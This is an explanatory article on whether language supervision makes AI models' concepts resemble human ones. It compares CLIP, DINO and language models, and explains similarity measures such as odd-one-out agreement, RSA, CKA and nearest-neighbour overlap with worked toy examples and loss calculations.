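# Does training on human language keep AI models' concepts close to human ones?

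## What would it mean for language to tie a model's concepts to human ones?

Neural networks trained on captions or text often sort the world much as people do. Two photographs of mugs, one white in daylight and the other dark blue under a desk lamp, have little in common pixel by pixel. The white mug may well look more like a white bowl in the same light. People would still caption both mugs "a mug", so training a network to match photographs with captions pushes it to treat the two mugs alike and ignore the color and light. If it does, the shared word is one possible cause. But mugs also share a shape and a use, which a network might learn without words, and people tend to photograph mugs in the same few ways, upright and with the handle showing.

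### Representations, concepts and words

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called its activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to every input. The important property here is which inputs get vectors near each other. One simple measure of nearness is the inner product K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If K is large for the two mugs and small for a mug and a bowl, the network has placed the mugs together. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a network and a person, agree on which things are similar. In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to whether a network pursues the goals people want, which is a separate question.

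A concept is a distinction that the network makes internally. It may be a cluster, with all mugs in one region, a direction along which some property increases, or a single feature that is active for some inputs and inactive for the rest. A concept doesn't need to have a word. For example, a network could separate images with a strong shadow on the left from all others, and English has no noun for that concept.

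In 1957, the philosopher J. L. Austin gave a classic reason to expect words to matter. He wrote that "our common stock of words embodies all the distinctions men have found worth drawing", and argued that those distinctions have survived many generations of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) quotes the passage and also reports that Austin trusted ordinary words mainly in practical matters and warned that "fact is richer than diction".

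Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a vocabulary to a codebook, a shared table that one party uses to encode a message and another uses to decode it. Each word points to an entry whose content is in the minds of the speaker and listener, and a community maintains the table. These codes are efficient. Color vocabularies in more than a hundred languages are near the theoretical optimum for compressing colors into words. But in one experiment that Xie and Alanwar cite, 100 people held between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", while each person assumed that the others shared their own, so "human concepts" refers to an average over people whose concepts differ.

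Mugs are a better test than dogs of whether language ties a model's concepts to human ones. Dogs and horses differ in anatomy and genes, whatever people call them. The distinction between a mug and a cup, or a bottle and a vase, depends largely on how people use and name the objects, and people call the same object a mug on one occasion and a cup on another.

### Four kinds of training

Language supervision is training in which captions, labels or other text supply the learning signal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and moves each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those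 of the other captions in the batch. The photographs of the two mugs end up with nearby vectors because their captions share a word, even though training never compares the photographs directly.

A self-supervised vision model learns from images alone. In the DINO family, developed mainly at Meta, the network receives several crops of one photograph and learns to produce matching outputs for them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used two large crops and eight small ones per image, and added a task in which the network fills in the representation of missing patches. If the photograph shows a mug, a crop of the handle and a crop of the rim must produce similar outputs. But nothing in the training pairs photographs of two different mugs, so if their outputs end up close together, the cause must be what mugs have in common or which photographs were in the training set.

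Language models learn from text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, consists mostly of predicting the next token. After "she poured the coffee into her", a good prediction gives high probability to "mug" and "cup" and almost none to "fork". This favors a representation in which mugs and cups are similar, even if the model is trained only on text. According to Xie and Alanwar, text contains the indices of the codebook and the relations among them, but the content behind each index has to come from the senses.

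In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying examples, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, this is part of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. The score can come from the preferences of human raters or from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. Using automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A check on the final answer does not directly constrain the concepts the model used to reach it. But a language model starts reinforcement learning with the concepts it learned in pretraining, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself.

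### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the language explanation, models have human-like concepts because they learn from human words. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models agree more closely with language models than vision models trained without captions do, and that this agreement falls after further training on a fixed list of image classes. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) cites a small comparison using the same architecture and images, in which adding captions strengthened fine-grained object categories and the representation of written text. Agreement with a language model is only indirect evidence of agreement with people.

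The shared-world explanation holds that any good learner arrives at the same concepts because the world has that structure. Huh and colleagues are its best-known advocates. They regard images and texts as projections of one underlying reality and name three pressures toward a common representation of it: few representations will serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and deep networks have a bias toward simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealized case. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur together from pairs that do not. For these networks the inner product of two representations approaches, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

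K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would produce. Mugs occur with kettles in kitchens, in photographs of kitchens and in sentences about kitchens. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, these statistics are identical in both media, and so are the similarities that the networks learn.

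The proof does not apply to the mugs, because two photographs with one caption break the one-to-one correspondence it requires. Huh and colleagues concede that, strictly, their argument fails for any lossy description, and the word "mug" contributes by leaving out the color and the light. The measured overlap is also modest. Their vision and language models reached 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports 0.215 for DINO models on different data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that part of the overlap may reflect spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the common structure but argues that the appeal to a deeper reality is unmotivated. For a comparison with human concepts, whether the models reflect a deeper reality probably matters less than whether the overlap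 would remain if no person had chosen the data.

That worry underlies the data-selection explanation, which holds that human-like concepts come from people's choices about what to photograph, record, keep and reward. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One collection favored side views, and another favored racing cars. Torralba and Efros trace such differences partly to keyword searches and partly to photographers, who tend to photograph objects in similar ways. They remark in passing that all the collections may share the photographers' habit. If so, their test could not detect it, and every model trained on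 photographs would absorb it. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes the larger, more diverse collections that followed, and networks that are much better at discovering patterns, including bias.

Training on images without captions still involves these choices. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images, which users had chosen to post and the platform had moderated. An automatic procedure selected 1,689 million of them for balanced coverage. The team added images that resembled those in chosen research datasets, and one training step in ten used only ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted by name. In a shorter trial, the curated data raised accuracy on iNaturalist, a test of species recognition, from 70.1% with the raw pool to 87.0%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 72.8%.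 Selecting images can evidently bring a model closer to some human categories without captions, though by very different amounts.

Language can also influence which images a model learns from, before any caption serves as a training signal. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP and DINO models on the same 2 billion web images but withheld the captions from the DINO models. From about 5 billion parameters upward, the DINO models matched or exceeded CLIP on average when used in systems that answer questions about pictures. However, the images came from MetaCLIP, a dataset that reproduces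 CLIP's word-based collection procedure, so the experiment tests the effect of training on captions but not the effect of using words to choose the images.

The three explanations differ most over models that lack one of the usual ingredients.

| Explanation | Vision model without captions | Protein model | Language model after heavy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Groups images more by appearance; weakest where categories rest on naming | No human concepts beyond chance overlap | Moves away from human concepts as text loses its share of training |
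| Shared world | Same categories as a captioned model, given enough data and size | Biologists' categories, where these follow real structure | Keeps concepts that track the world and may add new ones |
| Data selection | Human categories where people framed and filtered the images; fewer from unselected footage | Concepts that reflect which proteins people chose to sequence | Depends on what people choose to reward |

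A protein model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than from human language. If it forms a feature for something that biologists have also named, training on human language can't explain the match. A failure to find such features would be harder to interpret, because Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that must do many tasks. They allow that a narrow system, such as a predictor of protein structure, may rely on shortcuts. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the shared-world explanation difficult to refute with narrow models.

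More than one explanation can be true of the same concept. Austin thought ordinary words were reliable because they had survived long use, and on that view language largely preserves distinctions that the world makes useful. It is then hard to tell whether a model's concept of a dog comes from human language or from the world that language describes. Concepts that differ between languages are more informative, such as blue, for which Russian has two words and English has one. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often aim for systems that reason and perform like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

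### Why the answer matters

People who inspect a neural network mostly look for concepts they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat this as a communication problem and start from the premise that human and machine concepts overlap only in part. Where they overlap, an inspector can find the feature for a mug, or for a false statement, name it, and check whether it behaves as the name suggests. A familiar name misleads when the model's concept falls outside that overlap. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would give the unit's concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Xie and Alanwar, who argue that language belongs at a model's inputs and outputs and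 not in its internal representation, accept that a model built that way would be harder to audit.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts is more likely to widen once machines outperform people, because people do not yet know how to do what such machines do. The growing skill of larger models at writing and programming might suggest instead that the gap will close without help. But Hewitt and colleagues also point to prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes the answer, and nobody can work out why. Superior performance alone does not show that a program has unfamiliar concepts, since it can win by searching further with familiar ones. Only examining its representations would settle the question.

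Three claims are easy to confuse and need to be kept apart: that a model has human concepts, that it has concepts people can understand, and that it can talk in human words. People can learn to understand a model's concepts even if they didn't share them at the start. Hewitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond human knowledge and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were "alien, but learnable", and AlphaZero produces only moves, not words. A DINO model might group mugs exactly as people do and still be unable to name one. According to Fan and colleagues, the main limitation of vision-only models is that they can't sort images into named classes without further training.

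Fluent speech is weak evidence that a model's concepts are close to human ones. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still uses the word "elm" correctly, because the community includes experts who can. A language model trained on those experts' writing can produce correct sentences about elms even if nothing in its activations separates the two trees the way a botanist would.

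## How can a model's concepts be compared with people's?

Since fluent speech is weak evidence, researchers usually compare a model's similarity judgments with people's. They can't compare the concepts directly, because nobody can read out a person's concept of a dog as a list of numbers, and two networks generally have different numbers of neurons in no shared order. But a person and a network can both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a car, and most measures test for this kind of agreement.

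An invented example with four items shows how the measures work. The items are a dog, a wolf, a red car and a red apple, which form six pairs. The table ranks the pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6). Model A ranks the pairs as people do, except that it swaps their second and third, while Model B ranks them mostly by color.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog-wolf | 1 | 1 | 3 |
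| car-apple | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| dog-apple | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| wolf-apple | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| dog-car | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| wolf-car | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Model A is plainly closer to people, yet some of the common measures give both models the same score.

### Odd-one-out judgments and the THINGS data

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two, which implies that those two are the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out that this has an advantage over ratings because different people don't have to interpret a numerical scale in the same way. *From photos to sketches* measures the similarity of two objects as the share of triplets containing both in which people picked the third object.

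A model can do the same task without any further training. Muttenthaler and colleagues take the model's vectors for the three pictures and compute the cosine similarity of each pair,

S(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖).

In each triplet of pictures, the model's odd one out is the picture that is not in the closest pair. The score is the share of triplets in which the model's choice matches the human choice. Guessing gives a score of one third.

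The four items form four triplets, and each model agrees with people on three of them. Given the dog, the car and the apple, people pick the dog as the odd one out, whereas Model A picks the car. Given the dog, the wolf and the car, people pick the car, whereas Model B picks the wolf. The answer for each triplet depends only on which pair is closest, so most of Model B's errors in similarity don't affect its score, because they concern pairs that are never the closest. This matters less in a large collection, where each pair appears with many different third objects.

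The standard collection is THINGS. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Those objects form 1.06 billion triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200. To fill in the rest, the team fitted a statistical model that scores every object on 66 dimensions and predicts the choices from those scores. Many of the dimensions have an obvious meaning, such as being colorful or related to animals.

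The participants were given no definition of "odd" and were told only to focus on the object, so their answers mix several kinds of similarity. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separates three of them for 190 THINGS objects: looking alike, being the same kind of thing, and occurring in the same settings. A dog and a leash are similar only in the last sense. A model might therefore score low because it captures a different kind of similarity from the one most participants used.

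The choice of objects is a bigger problem for the question of language. *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019) started with a list of about 40,000 English words and expressions and narrowed it to 3,228 concrete, picturable meanings. Online workers then named a picture of each. This test eliminated 1,374 candidates, including 706 for which people used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay, and 630 for which the names were inconsistent. People largely agree on the names of the remaining 1,854 objects. Selecting objects this way favors human categories and leaves out many of the objects whose naming is unsettled, where the influence of words on a model would be easiest to separate from the influence of appearance. Hebart and colleagues warn that selecting objects to represent American English may bias the results.

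### Correlating two sets of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses every pair and not only the closest ones. The researcher computes the similarity of each pair of items for people, does the same for the model, and correlates the two lists. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, the formula for m pairs without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

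where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the example m is 6. Model A has two pairs that are each one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. For Model B the squared differences, from the top row of the table to the bottom, are 4, 1, 4, 4, 9 and 4. They add up to 26, which gives ρ = 0.26. RSA separates the two models clearly where the odd-one-out score did not.

A related measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is common for comparing one network with another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, arrange each network's activations in a matrix with one row per item and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. For two such matrices X and Y,

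CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of the pair's similarity in one network times its similarity in the other. CKA is therefore another way to compare two tables of similarities, and it reaches 1 when they are proportional.

Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a single number does not change CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does, and Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity essential. They prove that any measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are test items. Such a measure would score a wide network that groups dogs with wolves the same as one that groups dogs with cars.

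A model's concepts can correlate highly with people's even if they lack the finer distinctions people make. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models, one that only separates animals from vehicles and one that also arranges the species and the types of vehicle as people do. RSA can give both a similarly high score because the difference between animals and vehicles is much larger than the differences within either group.

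### Counting shared neighbors

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap uses only the items closest to each other. For each item i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbors in system A and in system B, counts how many appear in both sets, and averages over all n items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the formula as

s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

With k = 1, Model A gets the apple wrong because the apple's nearest neighbor is the dog instead of the car. Model B gets the dog wrong because the dog's nearest neighbor is the car. Both models again score 3 out of 4, compared with the one third expected by chance.

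Huh and colleagues reported a score of this type, 0.16, for vision and language models, using k = 10. The size of k affects the conclusion. When they varied k in a measure that gradually becomes CKA as k grows, the trend toward agreement was consistent at small values and less conclusive at large ones.

The number of items matters even more. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the original set of 1,024 image-caption pairs was too sparse. If a set contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will both pick those cars as the nearest neighbors of any other car, because nothing else is closer. In a denser set, the vision model picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a caption about the same make. For one such pair of models, the overlap between their 10 nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15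 million. Overlap between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the set grew.

The overlap between vision and language held up, however, when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection so that it always covered 1% of the items. The models place items in similar broad neighborhoods but differ in which items they place closest together within them. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring formula, which credits only one partner per item even though one caption can fit many pictures. A nearest-neighbor score is hard to interpret without knowing how densely the test set covers the relevant part of the world.

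### Matching without labels

All the measures so far assume that the model's dog corresponds to the human dog. Takahashi and colleagues drop this assumption. They give an algorithm two tables of dissimilarities, one from people and one from a model, without saying which row of one belongs to which row of the other, and the algorithm looks for the pairing that makes the tables fit best. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, minimizes

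Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all i, j, k and l. Here D and D′ are the two tables, and Γ_ik is the share of human item i that the algorithm assigns to model item k. The matching rate is the percentage of objects that end up assigned to themselves.

With four items and the ranks as dissimilarities, one can check all 24 one-to-one pairings by hand. For Model A, the correct pairing fits best, with a sum of squared differences of 2 over the six pairs of items. For Model B, the correct pairing gives 26, but another gives only 4, matching the human dog to the model's car, the wolf to the apple, the car to the wolf and the apple to the dog. In Model B, the two red things have the position that the two animals have for people.

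| Measure | Model A | Model B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out agreement | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1/3 |
| Spearman correlation (RSA) | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1/3 |
| Matching rate | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1/4 |

Unsupervised matching is the strictest of these tests, and it is sometimes too strict. Matching a model's "dog" to the human "wolf" counts as a complete failure, so Takahashi and colleagues also report how often an object is matched to the right one of 20 broad categories. There are also too many possible pairings of 1,854 objects to try them all. The team ran the search 500 times from random starting points, but it may still have missed the best pairing. A low matching rate can therefore reflect a failed search as well as a real difference between the model's concepts and people's.

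### Noise ceilings and shuffled baselines

People disagree with each other, so no model can match all of their judgments. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. If 17 of 25 people make the same choice on a triplet, a model that gives one fixed answer can match at most 68% of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 67.22% for THINGS, based on 1,000 triplets that 25 people each judged. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

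When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the ceiling rose from 67% to 86%. They regard 86% as an upper bound because the repetition came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but the gap suggests that people disagree partly because of stable differences in how they judge similarity, not just carelessness. A model at the 67% ceiling would therefore match the crowd's judgments as well as possible, but might not closely match any one person's.

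A score also needs a baseline for no relationship. The usual method is to shuffle the item labels in one of the two systems and recompute the score, many times over. In the example, there are only 24 possible assignments. For Model A, only the correct one reaches 0.94. For Model B, 7 of the 24 reach 0.26 or more, so its correlation is no evidence of a relationship.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why the baseline matters in comparisons between models of different sizes. The chance level of CKA grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items, so wider networks look more alike even when their activations are random. For nearest-neighbor overlap the chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. Depth causes a separate problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report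 the highest score, and the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. The remedy is to repeat the entire search on each shuffled version. Gröger and colleagues take a threshold τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores don't exceed, and rescale the observed score s to

max[(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0],

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 still means perfect agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

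After this correction, the trend toward agreement between vision and language models largely disappears when measured by CKA but remains when measured by nearest-neighbor overlap. Gröger and colleagues interpret the remaining trend as convergence on local structure. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of about a thousand items are not very local, and that the remaining agreement is the same coarse overlap they found. They are probably right about this, because shuffling can only rule out chance and can't show how fine the agreement is. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds a more demanding reference, the score between two models of the same modality.

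### Probes and brain recordings

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a human label, such as whether a picture shows an animal, from a network's activations x, using ŷ = w · x + b. The researcher fits w and b on some pictures and tests them on others. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the distinction in an easily accessible form. It doesn't show that the network uses the distinction, and since the researcher chooses the label, a probe can't discover a concept that nobody thought to look for. As a control, the researcher can fit the same probe to arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the human label mostly reflects the probe's own ability to learn labels.

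Muttenthaler and colleagues apply the idea to similarity. They learn a matrix W that transforms every vector x into Wx, so that the new similarities S(i, j) = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ) predict human choices. The probability that people keep items a and b together in the triplet i, j, k is

p = exp S(a, b) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)],

and training selects the W that makes the actual choices most probable, with a penalty on large entries.

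A learned map like this can create agreement that wasn't there before. If Model B's four vectors are linearly independent, some matrix can move them to any four positions, including ones that give exactly the human ranking. Its correlation would then rise from 0.26 to 1.00 even though the model hadn't changed. To guard against this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fit W on some objects and test it on others, and also on two datasets from a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen. Agreement improved there too, so W captured something general. But W was fitted to human judgments, so the improved score reflects what people can recover from a model, and only the score without W reflects how the model groups things by itself. A stricter option is to allow only rotations, which preserve all lengths and angles and so can't bring the dog any closer to the wolf. *The Platonic Representation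 Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares models using both rotations and unrestricted linear maps.

Comparisons with the brain often rely on the same kind of fitting. A volunteer looks at pictures in a scanner, and the researcher predicts the response at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's activations for the same pictures. With the model's activations in X and the brain responses in Y, both centered, the share of variance explained is

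R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where B contains the fitted weights. The value that counts is the one for pictures left out of the fitting, relative to a noise ceiling. Hebart and colleagues scanned three people who each saw 8,740 pictures, with 100 of them repeated in every session to measure the noise. For averages over the repetitions, a perfect model could explain up to 80% of the variance in early visual cortex. Single presentations are much noisier.

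Regression onto brain data has the same weakness as other learned maps, but on a larger scale, because a wide network offers thousands of activations to combine. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such fits can inflate the scores and may fail to identify the models that are really brain-like. Good prediction also doesn't establish that a network shares people's concepts, since visual cortex responds to edges and colors as well as to kinds of object. As a useful comparison, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* predicts brain scans from the dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices instead of from a network. This indicates where in the brain the responses follow the similarities people report.

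### Features that people predict or name

Similarity scores and probes test for concepts that people already have. Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite direction, by extracting features from a network first and leaving people to interpret them afterwards. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

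ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each active feature stands for one recognizable property.

To name a feature, a person looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes a short description. Suppose a feature in Model B is active for the car and the apple, and someone calls it "red things". To test this guess, a second person sees the description but not the activations and predicts which of several new pictures will activate the feature. A brick, a green apple and a polished black car would help, because the feature might respond to shiny surfaces and not to red. The score is the share of correct predictions. People can also predict from example pictures instead of a written name, which allows for concepts they can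 recognize but have no word for.

When a person can't name a feature, it is hard to tell why. The feature may represent something foreign to people, or it may be a by-product of the autoencoder, which splits or merges features depending on how many it has available. The person may also lack the expertise, as most people would with a feature for a particular chess position. Researchers also tend to present the features they managed to name, so the examples they present are a biased sample.

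Even so, only a method of this kind can find distinctions that people never thought to test. The odd-one-out task, RSA and nearest-neighbor overlap all depend on the items in the test set. A feature that is inactive for all 1,854 THINGS pictures doesn't affect any of these scores, even if it strongly affects the model's behavior elsewhere.

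## How do captions shape a vision model differently from images alone?

A similarity measure can show that a model groups mugs as people do, but not why. The reason has to come from training, which adjusts a network step by step to lower a number called the loss. If separating two kinds of image lowers the loss, the network tends to learn the difference. CLIP and DINO minimize different losses. Using the white mug and the blue mug, we can calculate how far each loss can fall when the network takes color into account.

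### CLIP: matching images with captions

The vectors from CLIP's image encoder and text encoder all have length 1, so the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. A batch of N pairs gives a table of N × N similarities, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. Let sⱼₖ be the similarity of image j and caption k, divided by a number τ called the temperature. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log (exp sⱼⱼ / Σₖ exp sⱼₖ) + log (exp sⱼⱼ / Σₖ exp sₖⱼ) ].

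The first fraction is a softmax over a row of the table and gives the probability of the correct caption for image j. The second is a softmax over a column and gives the probability of the correct image for caption j. The loss approaches zero only if every correct pair gets a probability close to 1. If the network gives all pairs the same similarity, the loss is log N, which is 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768.

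Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature τ from a starting value of 0.07, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a final value of 0.01. At that temperature, a difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes a difference of 5 in the table, which makes the caption with the higher similarity about 150 times as probable as the other.

Suppose a batch consists of the two mugs, both with the caption "a mug", and a white bowl with the caption "a bowl". For an invented, well-trained model, the table might look like this:

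| Image | "a mug" (white mug's caption) | "a mug" (blue mug's caption) | "a bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue mug | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| White bowl | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the white mug's row, two captions have the same text and therefore the same vector, so they get equal probability. The correct one gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁵ + 1) = 0.498, which adds −log 0.498 = 0.70 to the sum. Moving the bowl's caption further away would bring that term closer to log 2 = 0.69, but never below it. The bowl's row adds only 0.01.

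Color could help only in the columns, because there the network compares two images that differ. Suppose it uses color to raise the white mug's similarity to "a mug" from 5 to 7 and lower the blue mug's to 3. The network now matches the white mug's caption to the white mug with a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. But the blue mug's caption is the same text, so the network matches it to the white mug too. The blue mug gets a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of 4.02, and the average loss over the two columns rises from 0.70 to 2.02. In general, the two mugs' probabilities p and q add up to at most 1, so the average loss −(log p + log q)/2 is smallest when both are one half, where it equals log 2. Separating the mugs by color therefore doesn't lower the loss in the rows, and it raises the loss in the columns.

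The result changes if the captions are "a white mug" and "a blue mug". If each correct pair scores 10 and each mug scores 5 with the other mug's caption, the loss per mug falls to 0.01. The loss can fall just as low for a mug and a cup that look almost identical but have the captions "a mug" and "a cup". A network that ignores the difference between them has a loss of at least 0.69 on each whenever both are in the batch.

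Similar things often appear together in large batches. If "mug" appeared in exactly 20,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs, the limit, a batch of 32,768 would contain 1.6 of those pairs on average, and a batch of 256 would contain 0.01. In small batches, the network would mostly have to distinguish mugs from unrelated things.

The argument holds even though real captions seldom repeat word for word. Over many batches, the loss is lowest when the similarity between image x and caption t equals, up to a constant, log [P(t | x) / P(t)], the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' proof. If people would give two images the same captions equally often, this value is the same for both images for every caption.

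This result only concerns similarities between images and captions, so the two mugs' vectors could still differ in a direction that no caption uses, while barely lowering their similarity to captions. A color component of 0.2, for example, would lower the highest possible similarity from 1 to 0.98. CLIP's last step is also a linear layer, which can drop color from the final vector even if earlier activations contain it. The loss therefore doesn't train the network to represent differences that captions leave out, but it does little to remove those already there.

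### DINO: matching crops of one image

DINO matches crops of one photograph instead of matching images with captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) apply random alterations, called augmentations, to both large and small crops. These shift the colors, blur the crop, or invert its brightest pixels. A student network then receives all the crops, while a teacher network with the same architecture receives only the large ones.

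Each network outputs K numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities. They work like K categories without names. The student learns to predict the teacher's probabilities for one crop from a different crop of the same photograph. Its loss is

L = Σₓ Σ_{x′≠x} H(P_teacher(x), P_student(x′)),  H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ,

where x is one of the two large crops and x′ is any other crop. With eight small crops this makes 18 terms.

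Training directly updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's past weights. After each step, θ_teacher becomes λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_student, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1. The two networks could reach a low loss by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues subtract a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops one category from dominating, and use a low temperature, which stops the probabilities from becoming uniform. They also needed the slow average. With an exact copy of the current student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

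The augmentations affect what the network learns. Suppose the teacher has one category for pale objects and another for dark ones. If the crops keep their original colors, every crop of the white mug is pale, the student predicts the category easily, and the loss is close to 0. Suppose instead that the augmentations change each crop so strongly that either mug is equally likely to come out pale or dark. The student can't predict whether the teacher's crop is pale or dark, so its best prediction is one half for each category, and its loss is log 2. In CLIP, the loss for the two mugs could not fall below this value. DINO can reduce the loss by using its categories for something else, such as whether the object has a handle.

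People choose the augmentations. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, writes that they rely on prior knowledge about images and are meant to make the network ignore differences of "style" while keeping those of content. Without color changes, two crops of one photograph are easy to match by their colors alone. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) reports that color features then crowd out features for the kind of object. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that in a related method, SimSiam, stronger color changes during training left less color information in the representation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that losing color information hurts in tasks such as telling red cars from yellow ones.

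The network still uses some color, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) found far fewer color features in a network trained on augmented images alone than in one trained on class labels. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that networks trained on augmented images alone rely more on color than networks trained on labels. This may be because the augmentations usually change color only moderately. A dark blue mug may turn purple but seldom white. *Feature Dropout* (2022) also gives a reason to doubt that the augmentations are meant to remove color. Developers could do that by converting every image to gray, but they don't, because tasks such as identifying birds need color.

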